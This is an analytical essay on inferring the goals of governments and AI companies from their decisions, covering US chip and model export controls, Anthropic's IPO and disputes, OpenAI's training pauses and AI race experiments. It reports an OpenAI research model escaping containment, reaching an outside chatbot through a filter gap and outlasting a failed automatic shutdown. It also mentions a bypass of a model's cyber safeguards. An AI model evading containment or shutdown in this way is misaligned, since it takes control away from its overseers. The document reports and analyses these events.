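These methods usually assume that each government has a single set of goals. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that treating a state as a unitary actor can hide the causes of its behaviour. He proposed two other explanations. In one, governments act through organisations that follow established routines. In the other, policy results from bargaining among officials with different interests, and may be one that none of them would have chosen alone.

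The Soviet Union took great care to ship its missiles to Cuba in secret, but the crews who built the launch sites did little to camouflage them. Allison argued that the crews built the sites as they always had at home, where they had no need to hide them. An analyst who pictured the government as a single decision maker might instead conclude that Moscow wanted the Americans to find the missiles.

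A shift in influence among officials can also look like a change in a government's goals. Suppose that selling an advanced chip to China would earn American companies 40 units of benefit. Security officials put the harm to the United States at 80 units, and trade officials put it at 20. If both groups have equal influence, the government acts as though the harm were 50 and refuses the sale. If the security officials' share of influence falls to 30%, it acts as though the harm were 38 and approves the sale. The government would seem less worried about China to an outside observer, even though no official had changed their mind.

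### US controls on chips and AI models

Since 2022 the US government has changed its controls repeatedly. Each change could reflect new goals, new beliefs or a new balance of influence among agencies and companies:

| Policy | Changed goals | Changed beliefs | Changed balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022:** tighter controls on chips for China | Holding China back mattered more | Officials learned that chips were more important to military power | Security officials gained influence over trade officials |
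| **January 2025:** worldwide limits on chips and model weights, withdrawn in May | A new president valued exports more | New officials thought the limits would cost more than they achieved | Companies and allies that disliked the rule gained influence |
| **January 2026:** case-by-case licences for H200-class chips for China, with a 25% charge | Revenue and sales mattered more | Officials thought the chips had become less sensitive | Nvidia, which makes the H200, gained influence |
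| **June 2026:** licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models, withdrawn after 18 days | Security briefly mattered more than AI leadership | Officials learned of a way around the safeguards, then judged the risk lower | A warning from Amazon helped officials who already wanted controls |

Changed beliefs could plausibly explain the October 2022 controls. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and needed as large a lead as possible. Sullivan presented this as a response to a new strategic situation, although it sounds like a new goal. A government that had always wanted military superiority would act the same way once it realised how much chips mattered.

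Pressure from chipmakers is a less likely cause, since they stood to lose sales. Quah quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, telling American businesses in 2023 that defending national security "might make for a tough quarterly shareholder call". The balance between agencies could still have shifted, and public speeches are weak evidence of whether it did.

The Biden administration issued the January 2025 rule in its last days. As Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the rule put the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It also sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close allies had preferential access to chips, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import.

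The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. A change of goals is more plausible here because a new administration had taken over, but new administrations also bring new beliefs and new ties to industry. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the Commerce Department said the rule "stifled American innovation". The department strengthened other chip controls in the same announcement. The new officials may have wanted the same lead over China but thought that limits on friendly countries were a bad way to get it.

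In January 2026 the administration went further. The Commerce Department had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200, which was no longer the company's best. It now began to consider applications case by case, and the government would collect a 25% charge on the sales.

The charge makes the decision hard to interpret, because an analyst needs to know who bears it before inferring anything about the government's goals. Suppose again that a sale earns American companies 40 and the government thinks it does 50 of harm, and that the charge is 25. If the Chinese buyer pays the charge on top of the old price, the United States gains 65, and a government that had refused the sale would now approve it without changing its goals or beliefs. If Nvidia pays the charge out of its profit, the country still gains only 40. Approval then suggests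 that the government thought the harm had fallen below 40, or that it valued a dollar of its own revenue at more than $1.40 of Nvidia's profit.

The chip's age could also explain the approval. A government that always wanted to keep China one generation behind would restrict the H200 while it was the best chip available and allow sales after a better one arrived. Nvidia had also lobbied for access to the Chinese market, so the balance of influence may have shifted. The approval alone is consistent with all of these explanations.

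### Eighteen days in June 2026

The order against Anthropic left a fuller record of who did what. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it two days later on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

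On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone.

On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted all the controls. The government's basic goals probably did not change twice in 18 days. After the partial clearance, a Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had been working to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting its security. Officials could have held both aims throughout.

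The timing fits a change in beliefs better than a change in goals. News of the bypass came the day before the order, and in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cites a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows how such beliefs can reverse a policy while goals stay fixed. The paper models how quickly attackers and defenders would find a substitute for an AI model that its developer withholds. At its baseline rates, skilled attackers have a 61% chance of finding one within a year and defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the model therefore raises attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and defenders' by 50.

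If officials instead thought attackers had only an 18% chance of finding a substitute, release would help attackers much more, by 82 points. Anthropic told the government that users could get similar results from other available models. Officials who accepted this would have had less reason to restrict Fable 5. Commey notes that a full comparison must also count casual misuse, which release makes easier, and the fact that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

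But new information does not explain why Amazon's warning had such an effect. Herrera and Nolan report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials distrusted Anthropic after it widened access to Mythos. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. The warning may have given officials who wanted controls the evidence they needed to win the argument.

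The order was also the last move in a confrontation like those in the conflict games. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei refused. IAPP reported that a senior official called the controls "a last resort". If this is right, the order shows that the government preferred controls to backing down, but not that it preferred them to a quiet fix. Someone close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, before the warning, the government had given no sign that it saw a threat to national security.

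Allison's point about routines helps to explain the form of the order. Officials were worried about a flaw in the safeguards, but the Commerce Department's tools control exports, so it used a standard procedure for telling a company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software was generally not an export. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to people from every foreign country. An analyst who read the order as a measure of how much the United States valued its allies could be badly wrong.

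The competing explanations imply different forecasts. If the government issued the order because of its beliefs about cyberattacks, it should respond similarly to any company whose model poses the same danger. If it acted out of hostility toward Anthropic, other companies should face less risk of similar treatment. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported. That request favours the first explanation, but OpenAI agreed to it and received no order, so its case does not show whether the government would have treated OpenAI's refusal as harshly as Anthropic's.

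## What AI companies' conduct shows about their goals

AI companies seldom have to choose in public between their missions and their profits, so researchers have far fewer of these decisions to study than tariffs. Several such choices arose in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and filed to go public, and OpenAI twice paused training work on its strongest models.

### Four possible goals

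An AI company might want profit, a leading position in its market, a safer world or lasting control for its founders. Most companies probably want some mixture, which a modeller could write as

profit + a × market position + b × safety + c × founders' control

Here a, b and c measure how much profit the company would give up for one more unit of each of the others. Market position is separate from profit because a company might accept years of losses to stay ahead.

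| Goal | Conduct it predicts | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit** | Safety work only where it attracts customers or staff, or prevents costly accidents | Giving up money with no prospect of a return |
| **Market position** | Keeping up with rivals even at a loss, and supporting rules that hold challengers back | Supporting a rule that costs the leader most |
| **Safety or public benefit** | Costly restraint, and more of it as the danger grows | Weakening safeguards when only money is at stake |
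| **Founders' control** | Voting power that outlasts the founders' shareholdings | Giving outsiders the power to stop a project |

OpenAI describes its motives as mixed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they look at AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. They don't say how they would weigh these against each other when they conflict, which a forecaster needs to know.

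How fast a company develops AI is weak evidence of its goals, because a company that cares mainly about safety may try to stay near the front, just as one that cares only about profit would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that good safety practices spread when rivals copy them, and that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

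Choices that require a company to give something up are more useful evidence, but they don't directly measure its concern for safety. Suppose a company turns down a contract worth 50 in profit. If the refusal brings in new customers worth 30 and makes hiring easier by an amount worth 15, the company's mission only has to explain the remaining 5. Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen this hiring benefit, with many recruits choosing it because of some responsible practice, and that rivals then took an interest in the same practice.

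### Anthropic's public offering

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to consider more than shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists what the company must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

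Under Anthropic's filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote.

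These terms fit a desire for control very well. They also fit a safety mission, since founders who expected shareholders to demand faster releases would want them too. They fit profit less well, because investors usually pay less for shares that give them little say. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status alone could lead some investors to discount the stock. But if enough people wanted the shares anyway, the founders may have given up very little money.

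Anthropic's founders did not have to let a trust choose most of the board, so the trust seems to be evidence that control is not their main goal. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A dispute would be better evidence than the documents. If the trust's directors blocked a profitable launch that the founders wanted, and the founders accepted the decision although they had the votes to reverse it, control would be unlikely to be their main goal.

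The legal duty to balance three interests does not determine b, the value the company puts on safety. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when pursuing that benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic's descriptions of its sacrifices depend partly on the audience. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. A company has reason to understate such sacrifices to investors and overstate them to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*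 that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning also shows little about Anthropic's goals, because companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, although a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional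 retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The pursuit of profit and market position does not explain the refusal well, since Anthropic lost government business and gained a powerful opponent. The company warns in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

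But to infer a goal from the refusal, an analyst needs to know the cost Anthropic expected when it refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the business at stake was worth 100 and that Anthropic saw a 10% chance of a designation that would cost it another 1,000. The expected cost of refusing was 200, so an analyst who used the eventual cost of 1,100 would overstate the sacrifice more than fivefold. Anthropic's decision to keep its restrictions after the designation is better evidence because by then it knew the penalty was real, although it was challenging the penalty in court and might have expected to win.

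Either a safety mission or a wish to decide for itself how customers use its models could explain Anthropic's first refusal. The second explanation became more plausible in June 2026, when Amodei reportedly refused the government's request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. A company that wanted control would have refused both requests. Concern for safety could explain the second refusal only if Anthropic thought the risk was small, as it told the government. The two motives would lead to different choices if officials asked the company to withdraw a model that it agreed was dangerous.

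### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first slowdown on August 18, 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

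The second pause followed another escape. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the tighter controls the company has since adopted, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training.

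A company that cared only about profit might also have paused. Suppose a pause costs 20 and lowers the chance of another serious incident from 10% to 2%. If an incident would cost the company 300 in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause saves it an expected 24. Now suppose rivals' progress raises the cost of pausing to 30. A company that counts only its own losses would carry on, while one that also counts 300 of harm to other people would still pause, because it would expect to prevent 48 in combined losses and harm. An observer would need to see a pause that cost more than the company expected to save for itself to tell the two apart.

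OpenAI says its pause set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Altman had already told staff and the public that a shift toward safety would require sacrifices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he considered them worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. That confidence benefits the public and also helps sales.

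OpenAI may have given up less in the September pause than it seemed to. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that before the pause OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Such a company loses less by stopping a training run if it can use the same chips to serve customers. OpenAI was also facing resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

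Some of OpenAI's decisions seemed to go beyond damage control. It started a fresh training run instead of resuming with the model that had escaped. On September 28 it also delayed a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). These choices fit a goal of safety better than a goal of market position. But OpenAI made them under close scrutiny, and the delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A similar delay at a time of less scrutiny would be stronger evidence of a safety goal.

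On the day of that delay, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the proposal as a response to a new era of risk. A company that has already begun such work would also find the rule easier to follow than a rival that has not.

### Promises that depend on rivals

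Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which state what safeguards they will adopt as their systems become more capable. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the features these frameworks share include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. Companies can revise the frameworks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

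The clause is consistent with a goal of protecting market position, because it lets the company respond to competition instead of keeping a promise that puts it at a disadvantage. A company with a safety mission might also want it, because weakening its safeguards adds less to the total risk when a rival is already dangerous. Suppose weaker safeguards would raise the chance of OpenAI causing a catastrophe from 1% to 5%. If the rival's own chance is 1%, the total risk rises by about four percentage points, from 2% to 6%. If the rival's chance is 50%, the total rises by only two points, from 50.5% to 52.5%, because the rival would cause the catastrophe anyway in half of all cases.

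But a company that cared only about safety would accept even a two-point increase in risk only if weaker safeguards brought some other safety benefit, such as staying influential enough to improve the industry's standards. The framework leaves OpenAI's leadership to judge, after hearing from an internal advisory group, whether two points would "meaningfully" add to the risk.

The best test would be how a company responds when a rival's release creates a serious danger but takes few customers, or takes many customers but creates little danger. A company that lowered its safeguards only in the second case would be protecting its business.

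### Calls to slow the whole industry

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, which gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The second requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third requires coordination with other governments, including China's.

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they govern instead of the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei asked for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that after the November essay, the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The idea of rivals agreeing to slow down also helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, since companies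 that limit output together can raise their profits at customers' expense.

Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. As in the race models, a company with a safety mission would prefer a rule for everyone if slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. A critic could read Amodei's argument as an admission of self-interest, but it is also consistent with a safety mission.

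A better test of capture is which companies the proposed rules would burden. Suppose a law requires every AI company to pay 10 for an annual audit. A leader that earns 500 would hardly notice, but a challenger that earns 8 would have to close, and the leader might win its customers. A rule that restricts only the most capable systems would instead burden the leader most.

Amodei's November proposals include a rule of that second kind, which would make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that its filing warns it will lose to rivals if it fails. The rule would restrain that work, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to burden only smaller companies. It could still suit a company that was ahead and feared being overtaken, because rivals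 would also have to wait.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan. This is some evidence that it did not mainly protect Anthropic's lead, since rivals trailing Anthropic should have objected if it did. Altman and Musk may have shared Amodei's concern, or they may have expected to catch up more easily if Anthropic slowed down. They also gave up little by endorsing the plan publicly.

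### The leaked bill

On October 16, between Amodei's two essays, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

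The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, but the evaluators would need no licence and the companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill already before Congress, and concludes that Anthropic's business interests seem to have outweighed its safety concerns. The draft is more consistent with a goal of profit than Amodei's essays are. It is also consistent with a goal of control, because a law like this might have made it harder for the Commerce Department to issue its June order against Anthropic. But even a company devoted to safety might want a court to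 check officials it believed had acted unfairly.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a different account from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what the company's existing proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new. The company also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz replies that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for.

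The disagreement is partly about bargaining. Suppose Anthropic valued a strong law at 10, a weak one at 4 and no law at 0, but thought Congress would have a 30% chance of passing the strong law if Anthropic proposed it and an 80% chance of passing the weak one. Proposing the strong law would have an expected value of 3, and proposing the weak one 3.2, so Anthropic would propose the weak law even though it preferred the strong one. An analyst who assumed Anthropic had proposed the law it most wanted would be wrong about its goals.

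Critics also use "capture" to describe both a company that seeks strict rules its smaller rivals can't afford and one that seeks weak rules to prevent stricter ones. Anthropic could have pursued either strategy at different times, but an analyst who attributes both to self-interest has made no prediction. The company's actions when lawmakers have to choose between the FRONTIER Act and no federal law would be more informative, especially if it tells them the same thing in private as in public.

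### Disagreement inside companies

All of these interpretations treat a company as a single actor. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei made his own proposal about seven weeks later. He may have been responding to his staff, or he and they may have reached the same view after watching AI progress speed up over the summer.

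Employees can affect what a company does even if its leaders don't share their goals. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn 40 more than waiting, but ten valued researchers would resign in protest, at a cost of 5 each. Leaders who cared only about profit would wait, because the resignations would cost 50. If only six researchers were willing to resign, the cost would be 30, and the same leaders would release. Outsiders might then conclude that the company had become less concerned about safety.

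A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such conflicts. On October 9 the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

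Any company with valuable secrets, even one with a strong safety mission, might dismiss employees for mishandling them. A company that wanted to hide bad news from evaluators might use the same policy as a pretext. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety, and whether METR's access shrank afterwards.

The researchers also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If so, the dispute could change OpenAI's later conduct even if its leaders were right about the breach, because fewer employees would object to a risky release. A law protecting employees who report dangers to a regulator would have no effect in a model that treats the company as a single decision maker, but it could have a large effect in a company whose staff and leaders disagree.

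### Whether a listing or a law can change the goal

Going public could change a company's behaviour without changing its goals. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's filing reveals $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $16.8 billion. These commitments would make it harder for its leaders to give up revenue, however much they cared about safety. A modeller can represent the leases as a constraint without changing the company's objective.

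A change in who makes a company's decisions is harder to model. Anthropic's listing could reduce shareholders' power, although people often expect a listing to increase it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that investors with preferred shares elected one of the seven directors before the filing. Under the new terms, the founders' share determines the election of every director the trust does not choose.

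That arrangement may not last. Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose their special vote if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Suppose that delaying a model costs 100 in profit and prevents 60 units of harm. Founders who value preventing each unit of harm at 2 gain 20 from the delay, so they wait. Successors who value it at 1 would lose 40, so they release the model unless a law fines them more than 40. A forecaster who relied on a perfect estimate of the founders' goals would wrongly conclude that the successors would wait without a fine.

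The law can also change which goals directors may pursue. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that when Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to sell, even if they thought he would be bad for public debate. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. A government that made every frontier developer adopt such a charter, or abolished such charters, would therefore change the objective in the model as well as the rules. The policy that the forecaster was trying to assess would then make invariance fail.

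None of the race and regulation models described so far estimates a frontier lab's objective from its behaviour. A researcher might start by adapting Miao's method for chip foundries to infer the value of delay from the dates on which companies release AI models. But a late release could reflect concern about safety, a shortage of chips or a model that did not work well, and outsiders rarely learn when a model was ready. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could eventually supply some of this information, if the company lets them publish it.

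## Experiments with people and language models in the actors' roles

Outsiders can rarely tell what an AI company wants, but researchers can give people a goal by paying them to pursue it. They can then test whether actors with a known goal make the choices that serve it best, as structural models assume. One experiment put people in a simulated AI race, and a follow-up put language models in the same race. A separate project had language models play the governments and companies affected by US chip controls.

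### Racing for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company racing to develop a technology. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Han also co-wrote the model in which developers copy whoever earns more.

In each round, both participants chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each participant also earned a few points every round:

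| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize.

Winners who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of earning nothing from the race. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

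Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their behavior in the race. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

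The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. But the researchers added this group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that people responded to the size of the risk.

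### What optimising players would do

To see whether this result contradicts the theory, suppose first that each participant must choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings:

| Own strategy and rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe against a Safe rival** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
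| **Both always Unsafe** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Safe against an Unsafe rival** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, there are two equilibria, one where both players always choose Safe and one where both always choose Unsafe. At 60%, for example, switching to Unsafe against a Safe rival would lower a player's payoff from 59 to 48.6, and switching to Safe against an Unsafe rival would lower it from 27.2 to 5.4. Theory alone gives no unique prediction at either level, so finding the same behaviour at both does not refute it.

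Taking beliefs about the rival into account makes the result harder to explain. At 60%, Safe is the better choice only for someone who thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to play Safe, while at 90% the threshold is only 3%. Someone who thought the rival equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe would therefore choose Unsafe at 60% and Safe at 90%. If many participants had held that belief and calculated their best response, the 90% group should have been much more cautious.

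Participants could also respond to each other from round to round. Fernández Domingos and Han represent this with two more strategies, one that starts with Safe and one that starts with Unsafe, both of which then copy the rival's previous move. With these added, always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, then copy the other player's Safe moves and win by half a step at little risk.

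The only equilibrium at 90% is then to start with Safe and copy the rival after that. If both players do this, they choose Safe throughout. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, the copier stays half a step behind, loses the race and avoids the setback. The copier then earns about 16.6 on average, compared with 6.8 for choosing Unsafe from the start. The fuller theory therefore predicts no Unsafe choices at 90%, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

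Each participant played only one race, and people often need practice before they find the best strategy in an unfamiliar game. The failure is evidence against a model in which newcomers calculate perfectly, but it is weaker evidence about companies that employ analysts and have raced for years.

### A model that fits by adding noise

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results, with the same mix of imitation and random experiment as Han's earlier one. A player who compares two strategies switches to the other with probability

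1/(1 + exp(−β × extra earnings from switching))

where β is how strongly earnings influence the decision. When β is 2, they almost always copy a strategy that earns a few points more. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report that this version predicts Unsafe choices 99.2% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. Participants' behaviour was nowhere near so extreme.

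The best-fitting version of the model has a β of 0.01 and more random experimentation. At that β, a player switches to a strategy that earns 50 more points only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If earnings had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common and players would choose Unsafe half the time, which is close to what people did. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that people pursued payoffs in the way the model describes.

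A forecaster could also add noise to a structural model of AI companies, and the logit models used to estimate goals already include it. But the predictions depend heavily on how much noise is added. With the same payoffs, a model with little noise would predict that risky development collapses when the penalty rises, while one with a lot of noise would predict almost no change.

### Reacting to the rival

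After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker, although the paper's title stresses it. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis also accounted for participants' first choices. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point the other way, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players can only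 get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival.

In the researchers' preregistered statistical model, neither the rival's last move nor the participant's position quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers describe their findings as associations because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. A follow-up could settle whether they are causal by pairing people with a computer that moves at random.

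If people do respond mainly to their rivals, models in which firms watch each other and adjust, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, are a better starting point than models in which each developer chooses its level of safety once. The choice of model also affects which policies look promising. Raising the private penalty from 60% to 90% had no visible effect in the experiment, but a rule that kept one company from making the first unsafe move might prevent a chain of responses. The experiment did not test such a rule, and participants always saw what their rival had done, whereas AI companies often don't see what their rivals do.

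The researchers set the payoffs, so the experiment tests how people pursue a goal they are given and cannot show what an AI company or a government wants. It also leaves out the central feature of most AI race models, a disaster that harms every competitor. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the winner, so a player could avoid it by coming second.

People may bring their own goals into a laboratory experiment. Someone who plays Unsafe after a rival does may be trying to win £2, or may resent the rival for taking advantage. An analyst who assumed that participants cared only about points would treat choices made out of resentment as noise or mistakes. People with these two motives could respond differently to policy, because a larger fine would change the calculation of someone playing for the money but might not reduce the resentment of someone retaliating.

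### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Most were light models built for speed and low cost, though the group included Claude Opus 5. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

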